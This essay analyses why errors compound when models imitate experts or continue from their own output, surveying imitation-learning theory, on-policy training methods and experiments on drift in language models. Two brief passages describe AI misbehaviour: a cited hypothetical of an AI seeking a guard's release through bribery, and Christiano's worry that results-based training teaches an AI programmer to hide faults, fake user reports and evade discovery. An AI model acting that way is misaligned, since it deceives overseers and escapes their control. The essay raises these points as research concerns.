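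*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains why errors compound, using the example of a program that learns to drive in a video game. A person drives round the track, and the program learns to predict the person's steering from the image on the screen. The person keeps to the middle of the road, so nearly all the training images show the road from there. Eventually the program steers slightly differently from the person and drifts towards the edge. It now sees an image unlike those it learned from, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes it further out. No recording shows how to get back on the road, because the person never left it.

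The program's errors on held-out images were close to its errors on the training images, so by the usual test it had learned well. It still failed three or four times per lap, and more driving data did not fix this. Failures fell almost to zero with a method called DAgger, in which the teacher also supplied the right steering for situations the program had got itself into. In this case, a good score on situations from the teacher's driving did not predict the program's poor performance in situations its own driving produced.

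Now suppose a task has T steps, and the learner disagrees with the expert at a fraction e of the steps in the expert's own runs. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, one would expect Te of them. But a mistake may spoil everything after it. There are T steps at which the first mistake could happen, each with probability of about e, and each could cost up to T steps. The total extra cost is therefore at most

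$$T\times e\times T=T^2e$$

With T = 1,000 and e = 0.001, that is the difference between one mistake and a thousand, or every step of the task. The actual number depends on how far the effects of a mistake spread:

| Effect of a mistake | Expected mistakes in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None on later steps (Te) | 1 |
| Ten bad steps, including the mistake itself | about 10 |
| Every answer wrong until the next mistake | 284 |
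| Every later step wrong | 368 |
| Upper bound (T²e) | 1,000 |

*Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) describes a game that shows how the row with 284 mistakes could arise. In each round, the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons, labeled 0 and 1. In the first round, the correct button is the one that matches the picture. After that, a 0 means pressing the same button as last time and a 1 means pressing the other. A learner that copies a perfect expert learns this rule and gets every answer right until it slips once. From then on, the same rule gives the wrong button every time until the learner slips again.

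Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a sequence-prediction task that behaves in this way. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e}+\frac{1}{2}$$

which for small e grows in proportion to T²e. The setting is very close to language modelling, since the learner trains by teacher forcing and then has to continue from its own output.

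Ross and colleagues also show when the growth is only linear. Suppose that one wrong action adds a penalty of at most u if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner's error rate is e in the situations its own actions lead to, its total extra penalty over T steps is at most uTe. So mistakes must be easy to correct, and the learner must have a low error rate in its own situations, which a low error rate in the expert's situations doesn't establish.

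Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective length, meaning how long a single mistake can keep doing damage. This length varies widely in writing, so an error rate that leaves an essay readable can make a proof worthless. A misplaced comma affects nothing after it, but a sign error on page one of a derivation may make every later page wrong.

It is hard to apply e to text because a writer has many acceptable next words, while the driver usually has one right way to steer. Even a model that matched human probabilities exactly would often choose a different word from the one a particular person wrote, without making a mistake. A measure for text therefore has to compare probabilities instead of individual choices.

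### Errors over whole sequences

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) use such a measure and prove that the harm from errors need not grow with length. They study behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss, which is ordinary next-token training when the actions are tokens. The learner has m recordings of an expert, each T steps long, and picks the model from some class that gives those recordings the highest probability.

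The idea is to count the runs that go wrong instead of the wrong steps. If a learner disagrees with the expert at one step in a thousand, in runs of 1,000 steps, there might be one disagreement in every run, so that every run goes wrong somewhere. The disagreements might also all fall in one run out of a thousand, leaving 99.9 percent of runs perfect. The error rate per step is the same in both cases, and the T²e bound has to allow for the first, which is worse.

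To tell these apart, Foster and colleagues compare the expert's probabilities P and the learner's probabilities Q over complete sequences. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. Because log losses add up across a sequence, training treats each recording as a single observation of a complete run. If the class contains M models and one of them is the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen model satisfies

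$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(P,Q)\le\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{m}$$

The length T doesn't appear.

The rest of the proof relates this distance to performance. Assume for now that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and let ρ be the probability that the learner and expert disagree at least once in a run. Until they first disagree, they take the same actions and see the same situations. The probability of a disagreement is therefore ρ whether the run follows the expert's actions or the learner's, so a measurement of ρ on the expert's runs also holds for the learner's.

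After the first disagreement, the proof simply assumes the worst and writes off the whole run. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the learner falls short of the expert by at most Rρ. Since ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, this gives

$$\text{shortfall}\le\frac{8R\ln(2M/\delta)}{m}$$

With a million candidate models, 14,000 recordings are enough to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the shortfall is at most 1 percent of R, whether each run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The learner doesn't need demonstrations of how to get back on the road, because with enough recordings it hardly ever leaves it.

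The new result doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound is still the correct worst case for a given e. It is about how e behaves after training with this loss on complete sequences, and it holds only under several conditions.

The set of policies the learner can represent must include the expert's policy. The video-game driver probably didn't meet this condition. Training with DAgger showed that a linear function of the screen image could steer well enough, but such a function presumably couldn't reproduce a person's steering exactly, so more data didn't help.

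The model must also use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. The dependence on length returns if each step has its own parameters, because ln M then grows in proportion to T, or if longer tasks need a more complex model.

The total reward for a run must stay within a fixed range, as it does when a program is scored only on whether it works. If each step is rewarded separately, R grows with the number of steps T, and so does the shortfall.

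People's writing also breaks the assumption that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. For an expert who acts partly at random, Foster and colleagues still get a bound that doesn't depend on T when the total reward has a fixed range, but the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. With the same million models and 14,000 recordings, a standard inequality limits the shortfall to about 5 percent of R instead of 1 percent. If every step earns its own mark, keeping the total shortfall below a fixed number of marks can require recordings in proportion to T², even if the learner can consult the expert as it goes.

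The guarantee concerns the distance between whole sequences, which matters for language models because a constant excess loss per token adds up over a longer text. The error can be independent of length only if training reduces the excess per token in proportion as texts get longer. The theorem describes conditions under which that happens, but a single average loss doesn't show whether they hold.

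Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with neural networks as experts. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall didn't increase as the length went from 50 to 500 steps. During one training run on the walking task, loss on held-out recordings also tracked the reward the learner earned on its own. These conditions favor the theorem, since the learner had the same architecture as the expert and so could in principle copy it perfectly.

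The result was different in their one language task, where a small transformer had to close a string of nested brackets in the right order by copying another transformer that could do so. For a fixed number of recordings, its failures increased with length. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert, and a rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the network's weights, did rise with length. That fits the theory, but it also means sharing parameters across steps isn't enough to make the error independent of length.

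### When no available model matches the data

A model class is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that error can then grow with output length again. In some cases, the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the data distribution, while the model with the lowest log loss has one of order ε²T, up to a constant ceiling, where T is the output length. More data doesn't help, because the worse model has the lower expected log loss.

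Suppose people write documents of 1,000 tokens, and one in a thousand uses an unusual notation. Model A writes ordinary documents exactly as people do, but it never learned the notation and gives each token in documents that use it a tenth of the probability it should. Model B knows the notation but has a one-in-a-thousand chance, at every token of every document, of writing something no person would.

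| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per token, in nats | 0.0023 | 0.0010 |
| Documents written without a slip | about 99.9% | 37% |

Model B has less than half the excess loss of model A, so next-token training would select B, although A is far better at writing complete documents. A's loss is high because it is penalized at all thousand tokens of a document in the unusual notation, even though one failure would have been enough to spoil that document. The factor of T comes from this repeated penalty.

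Rohatgi and colleagues describe the problem with an approximation factor C. With unlimited data, a method with factor C finds a model whose squared distance from the data is at most C times that of the best model in the class. For log loss, C can be infinite, because a model that gives zero probability to something people write has infinite loss, however good it is otherwise. If no model ever gives a token less than 1/W of its true probability, C is of order T ln W, with a further factor that depends on the desired confidence. Some adjustments to the loss remove most of the dependence on W, but the factor of T remains.

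They also prove that no other choice of per-token loss can remove it in general. When each position has its own parameters, minimising a sum of per-token losses always fixes the model's predictions one position at a time, without looking ahead. For every method that does this, there are data on which C is at least of order T, even with unlimited samples.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound. Its proof uses model classes that, unlike transformers, don't share parameters across positions. Also, the best model in the construction has a squared distance of only 2⁻ᵀ from the data, which is about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 tokens, and a distance a hundred times as large would still be negligible. So the theorem rules out a better general guarantee, but it doesn't give an example of long outputs going badly wrong. The result specific to log loss is more worrying, because the distance in that case can grow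 until it reaches its maximum.

The data contain enough information to avoid the problem. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, compares models by the probabilities they give to whole sequences and limits how much any one sequence can count. In the example above, it would choose model A, because each document in the unusual notation could count against A only once. Its factor C doesn't grow with length. But it has to compare every model with its strongest rival, which is impractical for large models.

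Rohatgi and colleagues looked for a practical alternative in a simplified class of language models. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient method can keep C close to constant for that class. For sequences of zeros and ones, a method that learns blocks of K tokens at a time can modestly improve C, to about T/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

### Which case language models fall under

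There are good reasons to think language models are misspecified. A network of limited size has to represent all the text on the internet, and a model that can see only the last 100,000 tokens can't reproduce a dependency that reaches further back. Many developers also train small models to imitate larger ones that the small models may be unable to match. In 2015, Bagnell called the assumption that the model class contains the true function "far too strict" in general, though he was writing about much simpler predictors.

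The Chinchilla law seems to support the same conclusion. Its term for model size is about 0.08 nats per token at 70 billion parameters, and more training data does not reduce it. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds up to about 80 nats. But the law is a fitted curve, and Kim and colleagues found that the limits of such curves depend partly on the training recipe. Some of the 0.08 nats may therefore come from imperfect training rather than from limits on what the network can represent.

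Some kinds of misspecification are also less harmful than others. Foster and colleagues show that the error is again independent of length if some model in the class is close to the data in χ² divergence, a stricter measure that gives great weight to sequences people write much more often than the model would. In the invented example, A has a huge χ² divergence, because a tenfold error at each of a thousand tokens multiplies out to a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody has measured which kind of misspecification real models have, and doing so would be hard because it requires knowing the true probabilities of long texts.

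Even if some setting of the parameters did match human text exactly, the guarantee would be of little use at present. For a model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, ln M is about 780 billion, so m would have to exceed 780 billion complete documents for the bound to be informative. Chinchilla's entire training set was 1.4 trillion tokens, which would be less than two tokens for each of those documents. A better measure of complexity than M, the number of possible models, would give a smaller figure, but Foster and colleagues leave finding one for general classes as an open problem.

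The theory of misspecification has a similar limitation. An approximation factor is informative only if the best available model is very close to the data. If its distance over a long text is already near the maximum, multiplying that distance by T is practically no different from multiplying it by 1. Rohatgi and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their notion of misspecification is meaningful for language-model pretraining, and they ask for one that would still give guarantees when the best model is far from the data. Real models could easily be that far from the data and still write well, if most of the difference is harmless.

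LeCun made another point in the interview that doesn't depend on length. He thought developers could train a model to answer perhaps 80 percent of what people ask, but that the training prompts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and a model will produce nonsense when a prompt is different enough from them. The theorems of Foster and colleagues and of Rohatgi and colleagues don't cover such prompts, because they assume that a model starts from the same mix of situations in use as in training. The bound from Pinsker's inequality doesn't cover them either.

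## The view that loss measures ability and later training supplies agency

The third view of prediction loss builds on the fact that developers can also train a model on situations that ordinary text leaves out. It holds that pretraining teaches a model how the world works, even over long spans of time, and that a modest amount of further training gets it to apply this knowledge to long tasks. If so, a low loss is good evidence of ability, and a base model that can't carry out a plan may need only a little more training to do so.

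### Short predictions about long processes

In November 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI systems wouldn't gain a decisive advantage over people by planning further ahead. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the discussion under the essay that a system trained on many short tasks can still learn how events unfold over longer periods. He noted that language models trained only to predict the next token could already judge fairly well what an action would lead to later. He expected that developers could quickly fine-tune a smart system to pursue long-term goals, even if it had no complex abilities beyond those that lower the loss.

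A comment under *The Scale Problem in AI* gives an example of why short tasks might teach such things. In it, an AI exists for 15 minutes at a time and wants a guard to release it. The AI doesn't need a plan for next year, but it does need to know that the guard hates his job and plans to quit within three months, because that affects whether he will take a bribe. If the AI chooses its actions by an explicit search through possible futures, a developer could lengthen its plans by letting the search run further ahead.

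That last step may fail, because a search that looks a year ahead by applying a one-day prediction 365 times can accumulate errors in the same way as a long rollout. Language models also have no setting for how far ahead to search, so something else has to get them to use what they have learned.

Christiano accepted part of the opposing case, that training on short tasks makes AI systems worse at complex skills whose results take a long time to judge. In his view, most planning takes little time even when it concerns distant events, as when someone spends an afternoon on a ten-year plan. He was less sure about forming new concepts or coming to understand a field deeply, which may take a long time. Another reply in the exchange, *How could the AI gain practical understanding of long-term planning*, gave a more optimistic forecast, that models' grasp of long-term events would keep improving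 even if the training tasks got no longer.

### Letting an expert correct the learner

Exposure bias means that a model has never seen the situations its own errors create and has never been shown what to do in them. On-policy training solves the first problem by training the model on situations it has brought about itself. On-policy methods differ in how they teach the model what to do in those situations.

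DAgger, the method that nearly eliminated the video-game driver's failures, relies on an expert. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to copy the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and its mistakes take it into situations that the recordings lack.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action an expert would take there.
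4. The learner trains again on all the labels collected so far, and the loop returns to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert can take over some of the steps so that an unskilled learner doesn't fill the collection with situations a better one would never reach. After the last round, the developer keeps the version that did best on a validation test.

Each new version makes different mistakes from the one before, so it meets situations that its training data didn't include. Training each version on all the data collected so far addresses this problem. For suitable loss functions, the average error across versions, each measured in the situations it meets, comes close to the error of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one version must do as well as the average, so it has a low error rate in the situations it brings about. As long as mistakes are easy to correct, the total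 penalty for its mistakes then grows only in proportion to the task's length.

DAgger therefore fills both gaps, but Foster and colleagues prove that if the learner can represent the expert exactly and shares its parameters across steps, consulting the expert during training can't, in general, improve on ordinary next-token training. Any advantage has to come from special features of the task or from a learner that can't copy the expert perfectly, as was probably the case for the driver. DAgger also needs someone to provide the labels. A driver can say which way to steer from the edge of the road, but it is much harder to name the best next word for a paragraph that a model has already muddled. Ranzato and colleagues call such labeling generally intractable for text.

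### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues designed scheduled sampling to get the benefit without an expert. At each position during training, the model receives at random either the true previous token or one that it has just produced. At first it nearly always receives the true token, but it receives its own more and more often as training goes on.

For image captions, this raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing some true tokens with random words, rather than the model's own, raised it to 29.2, so roughly a fifth of the gain came from training with noise of any kind. A model trained only on its own tokens from the start scored 11.2.

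The method fills the first gap but not the second, because the target is still the next word of the human text, whatever the model has just written. This causes worse errors than the occasional doubled word. Suppose half the phrases in a data set are "red apples" and half are "green pears". When the model's own first word replaces the true one, it is independent of the target, so "red" is followed by "pears" half the time. If the replacement happens half the time, the model with the lowest training loss will write a mismatched pair a quarter of the time. Ordinary training on the same phrases would never teach it to do that, so the fault is in the method and more data can't fix it.

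### Reinforcement learning from a score

The proposal of Ranzato and colleagues does without a correct next word altogether. The model writes a complete sentence, and a program gives the sentence a single score r. The method compares this with b, the score it expected, and moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\ln q(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that raises the following quantity fastest. A sentence that scores better than expected becomes more likely, and one that scores worse becomes less likely. Next-token training uses the same sum, but computes it on human text and replaces r − b with 1. In this sense, reinforcement learning is next-token training on the model's own writing, with each piece weighted by how well it turned out.

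Every word in a sentence gets the same weight, including the bad words in a good sentence, so it takes many attempts to separate the useful words from the rest. The method also can't start with a model that picks words at random. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences, and such a model will practically never write one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues never got training from a random start to converge in a reasonable time.

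Their solution, MIXER, begins with ordinary next-word training. One of their trained models had a perplexity of about 50, and at 50 plausible words per position the number of ten-word sentences falls to about 10¹⁷. Many of those are acceptable, so the model now fairly often writes something worth rewarding. MIXER then applies reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each sentence and extends it backwards in stages until it covers the whole sentence. This is a small example of the third view, in which lowering the loss lets reinforcement learning find good answers.

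| Task | Next-word training | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

ROUGE, like BLEU, measures word overlap with a human reference. MIXER did best on all three tasks, although its margin over scheduled sampling was small on two of them. Its models also became good at the specific score they were trained on. Headline models trained on BLEU reached 9.3 on that score, while those trained on ROUGE reached only 5.8. The outputs were at most about 25 words long, so the experiment is weak evidence about long work.

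### Reinforcement learning on results

The philosopher Toby Ord describes the current version of this view in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Until about 2023, developers improved their models mostly by scaling up pretraining. Since then they have put more and more compute into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, or runs commands and reads the output, before an automatic checker grades the result.

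This addresses exposure bias much better than word overlap does. All the contexts come from the model's own actions and the environment's responses to them. If the model makes an early mistake, then notices and repairs it, the attempt passes, and training makes that behavior more likely. An attempt with an unrepaired mistake usually fails. Training therefore rewards recovery directly, which fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that earlier mistakes don't affect models that reason before answering.

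But later training fills the gaps only for the tasks in its training set. On a new kind of task, the model makes new mistakes in situations it has not practiced, and many valuable tasks have no checker.

Christiano raised a further problem about what the training teaches a model to aim for. A business that employs an AI programmer gets better code if it runs the code and judges the results than if it judges whether each step looks sensible. However, judging results also rewards software that hides faults or fakes user reports. If the business discovers the tampering and trains against it, it might get an honest programmer. It might instead get one that plans far enough ahead to avoid discovery, in which case later training would have supplied more agency than the business wanted. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40 percent chance that such tampering would become a significant problem under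 roughly the methods then in use.

### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, denied in *A Bear Case* (2025) that pretraining gives models an ability that later training could turn into agency. Ruthenis accepted the scaling laws but objected that they measure perplexity, not usefulness in the real world. Ruthenis defined agency as staying on target even after a task has grown very complicated compared with the patterns one started from, and thought models had only memorised more patterns, which let them go a little longer before failing. Software agents still broke down in complex codebases, and agents playing games got stuck in loops.

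Ruthenis also argues from the failure of early agent programs. AutoGPT, from 2023, did little more than prompt a model to set itself tasks and carry them out. Ruthenis thought that if models had even rudimentary agency, a program that simple would have brought it out.

I don't find this convincing, because prompting is a weak test of what training can bring out. Asking a model to think step by step helped somewhat from the beginning, but long and effective reasoning appeared only with reinforcement learning. In 2025 the s1 project then produced such reasoning by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 worked solutions. So a short training run can bring out an ability that prompting can't. Agency may not be such an ability, but AutoGPT couldn't have settled whether it is.

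A better argument for the bear case is that reinforcement learning requires successes to reward. If a model completes a project once in a million attempts, and each attempt takes a million tokens, a developer must generate a trillion tokens per success. Developers usually avoid this by training on tasks that the model completes about half the time, and lengthening the tasks as it improves. The bears expect this method to stop working at some task length, and the third view is right only if it keeps working.

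Ruthenis's predictions from March 2025 have had mixed results, and the one about mathematics has failed. Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning wouldn't solve mathematics, and doubted that it would bring major advances even in fields with checkable answers. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, describes ten more results by an early version of OpenAI's Astra, each costing less than $2,000, on problems where the main result hadn't advanced for at least a decade. Ruthenis had explicitly allowed for this sort of outcome, writing that if mathematics were solved, the other predictions might not hold either.

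Ruthenis was partly right to expect only subtle improvements from ever larger pretrained models. Ord reports that OpenAI quietly retired GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining as its predecessor. But Ruthenis extended this forecast as far as GPT-6 and expected reinforcement learning to do little to make up for the small gains. Software agents have improved faster than Ruthenis expected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks that models would complete half the time already looked clearly too low by early March.

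Ruthenis also predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in particular environments but that they would fail outside them. This prediction has held up better. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists complex real-world tasks among the things models still struggled with in mid-2026. The experiments it discusses include a real café and shop where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

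Ruthenis had expected rival accounts to lose nearly all their plausibility by the end of 2025. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was more confident than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI (artificial general intelligence), but still gave them about a 20 percent chance of becoming a transformative technology or something more extreme.

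*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* makes a pessimistic case about language models that could hold even if they progress in mathematics. It argues that models could automate formal proof without being able to think of anything new, because they can recall far more theorems than a person and consider more of them at once. It assigns a probability of about 80 percent to outcomes in which language models never become generally intelligent and their progress ends in disappointment. This position is coherent but harder to test, since it allows for success on almost anything with a checkable answer. Its claim that models had yet to do anything innovative is also hard to maintain now that a model has found a counterexample that mathematicians had missed for 80 years.

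### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Ord accepts that reinforcement learning works, and asks how much a model can learn from it. In pretraining, each token brings new information. A token can provide at most about 16 bits, which is enough to pick one out of 50,000 to 100,000. Once a model can predict text well, each token provides less information, about 3 bits for most of training by Ord's estimate. This quantity is the loss measured in bits, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.86 nats is equivalent to 2.7 bits.

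In reinforcement learning with a pass or a fail, the model learns one thing per attempt, however long the attempt was. If it passes with probability s, the verdict carries on average

$$-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

bits. This comes to 1 bit when s is 50 percent, and to only 0.08 bits when s is 99 percent, because a pass is then hardly news. Training a nearly reliable model to be more reliable is therefore especially slow.

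| Tokens per attempt | Most bits per token | Pretraining's advantage, at 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 times |

The 10,000-token row roughly matches reasoning models in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition. Ord guesses that agents used about a million tokens on the longest software tasks they could then complete half the time. A million such attempts would use a trillion tokens and yield at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, while pretraining on the same number of tokens provides about 375 gigabytes.

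The disadvantage grows with the length of the task. If the number of tokens a task needs is proportional to the time a person would take, a task ten times longer gives a tenth as much information per token. On a month-long project, the model would get one bit a month.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord cautions that they may matter less than they appear to. Developers can give partial credit, though a finer score may add only a few useful bits. The bits also differ in value. Whether a program works is nearly always worth knowing, while much of pretraining's information is the exact wording of text such as hasty message-board comments. The fitted curve gives a rough estimate of this waste, attributing only about 0.36 of Chinchilla's 2.7 bits per token to excess loss. Counting only the excess cuts pretraining's advantage about sevenfold, which makes little difference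 to a factor of a million.

The number of bits a model needs matters more. Picking out one strategy from a million that the model already knows takes about 20 bits, while teaching it a new field might take billions. Ord's estimate therefore fits the third view fairly well, provided that pretraining has already taught the model what it needs. The estimate also suggests that reinforcement learning is unlikely to teach what pretraining left out.

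Ord thinks the method succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems far surpassed people at the games they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects the same of language models, with large gains on the tasks developers choose and fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. If so, later training supplies agency one area at a time, and a good result on software tasks is weak evidence that a model can run a café.

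### What the view predicts about loss

On this view, a base model's behaviour is a poor guide to its ability, because predicting text is a different aim from completing a task. Given a bug report, a base model may well continue with a complaint from a second user, since that often comes next on a web page. A better base model will write a more realistic complaint but still won't fix the bug.

On this view, loss should rank base models by how capable they can become after post-training, not by how they act before it. If two base models are trained on similar text with the same tokenizer and then given identical post-training, the one with the lower loss should do better on long tasks, even if neither could do them beforehand. It would weaken the view if models with equal losses performed very differently after the same post-training, or if enough reinforcement learning let the model with the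 higher loss catch up.

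## Whether models drift or recover when they continue from their own output

The theorems on error growth don't determine how fast real models go wrong, because that depends on how well a model predicts when it continues from its own output. Researchers began to measure this in 2019, at first on small models and with conflicting results. Later experiments on larger models found clear signs of drift, and also ways to reduce it.

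### Entropy that rises with length

A model's uncertainty about the next word is one sign of drift, and it can be measured without a judge or a reference text. After each word it writes, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the entropy of these probabilities is high when they are spread over many words. If a model's text were statistically identical to human text, its average entropy while writing would equal its loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared the two quantities in four models, expressing both as perplexities.

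| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2's perplexity was about two and a half times as high on its own text as on human text. The entropy of its generated text began near its loss on human text and rose as it wrote more.

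The two models in the middle rows learned from the same corpus and had nearly the same perplexity on human text. On their own text, one model's perplexity was two thirds higher and the other's was less than a quarter higher. So two models with similar losses can drift by very different amounts.

Braverman and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model that shows how bad the drift could be. It writes like a person, but at each word it has a 1 in T chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text, where T is the number of words in the text. For a 1,000-word text, its excess loss is only about 0.001 nats per word, but on average 37 percent of its words are random.

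A correction that looks one word ahead reduced the drift in an LSTM. It slightly lowers the probability of any word after which the model's next prediction would be very uncertain. A single number, chosen to minimize loss on human text, sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowered the perplexity of the model's long outputs by almost 20 points.

Entropy is only an indirect measure of quality. It is very low when a model repeats one phrase forever, and it rises when a writer turns to an unusual subject, even if the writer makes no mistakes.

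### Replacing the model's words with human ones

If a model's own output makes its later text worse, the model should write better when it continues from human text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a transformer they had trained on Wikipedia. They gave the model the first 20 tokens of an article, then a longer passage, the prefix, from either the real article or the model itself. The model then wrote another 20 tokens, and they compared the continuations.

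BLEU scores were at most 0.3 percent higher after human prefixes than after the model's own. The advantage didn't grow as the prefix lengthened from 20 to 100 tokens, as it should have if errors were building up. It grew only on a measure of the text's variety, from 0.2 to just 1 percent.

Word overlap can miss subtle damage, so they also compared next-word probabilities. To know the correct probabilities, they used a large model in place of human writers and trained a smaller model on its text. The smaller model's predictions were 1 to 3 percent further from the large model's after prefixes the smaller model had written than after prefixes the large model had written, again with no upward trend.

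Severe damage to the prefix did have an effect. Shuffling its words nearly doubled the error in the next-word probabilities, and replacing 30 percent of them at random lowered BLEU by around 10 percent. But the effect of shuffling shrank as the model wrote more text. Tianxing He and colleagues called this self-recovery and suggested that it keeps errors from building up. They titled the final version of the paper *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021).

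Human raters noticed little difference either. On a scale from 0 to 5, continuations of 60-token human prefixes averaged 3.61 for quality, and continuations of the model's prefixes averaged 3.59. For consistency with the preceding text, the averages were 3.93 and 3.80.

We would also expect a small effect because a model mostly writes the kind of text that was common in its training data, which is also what it predicts best. To get a large effect, He and colleagues had to invent a model that tends to write openings it continues poorly, and they argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce one.

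These experiments mostly show recovery of style. In one example, the prefix was a jumble of words from an article about Frank Headlam, an air force officer. The model continued with a grammatical sentence about who replaced Headlam in October 1942, but the test did not check whether that sentence fitted the rest of the article. Fluent sentences are not enough in a novel if they contradict earlier chapters. He et al. point out that a model that ignored its context would pass their tests, because a corrupted prefix could not make its output worse.

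### Accumulating errors in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They had the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, and used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia in place of the human writer. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. They then compared the total with what it would have been if GPT-2 had made the same average error on its own text as on human text. The excess over 512 tokens depended on the method of choosing each token:

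| Method of choosing the next token | Excess error | Share of four-token sequences that are repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five most probable continuations) | 70% | 81% |
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens, up to 94% of the probability | 49% | 22% |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 17% |
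| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | | 3% |

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's next-token probabilities before sampling. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as near-quadratic because the excess percentage rose almost in proportion to length, but the quadratic part was small. GPT-2's errors made further errors more likely, and with plain sampling this raised the total to 1.39 times what it would have been without accumulation. The worst-case bound of T²e allows for 512 times.

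The loss gave little indication of the average error on GPT-2's own text; the correlation between them was only 0.40. Its correlation with the average error on human text was 0.9997, as expected, because those two quantities differ only by a constant. Each point in the comparison is a different length of text from the same model, so the correlations don't show whether a model with a lower loss would drift less.

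### Why the two studies disagree

He and colleagues tested prefixes of at most 100 tokens, which may explain part of the discrepancy but not all of it. If the excess in GPT-2 grows linearly, the error under plain sampling should already be about 15 percent above normal at the hundredth token, but they found 1 to 3 percent.

The choice of measure probably matters more. BLEU scores and the distances that He and colleagues used have a maximum, so one absurd prediction can't change the result much. KL divergence has no maximum, so a few predictions that give the right word almost no probability can make up most of the total. Both results could be correct if a model usually predicts well from its own text but occasionally fails badly.

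The models' training data also differed. The transformer in the prefix experiment was trained on Wikipedia and continued Wikipedia articles, whereas GPT-2 was trained on general web pages and compared with a reference that had been adjusted to Wikipedia. If GPT-2 begins an encyclopedia entry and shifts into the style of a blog, the reference still predicts encyclopedic text, so the measured error grows even if the result is a good blog post.

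The percentage increase in error also depends on how large the error was to begin with. The smaller model in the prefix experiment had a perplexity of 84 on Wikipedia, against 24 for the model it was imitating, so its predictions were poor whatever the source of the context, and any further damage is a small percentage of a large error. GPT-2 and its retrained copy are closely related, so their predictions presumably differ less on human text, which makes the same damage a larger percentage.

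Another reason to be careful with the GPT-2 figures is that nonsense written by GPT-2 is unfamiliar to the reference model too, and two similar models may agree about how it continues. That might be why temperature 1.2, which gives the most random text, has the lowest excess error in the table.

Neither study therefore refutes the other. For a few hundred tokens, small models can remain fluent while their predictions get gradually worse.

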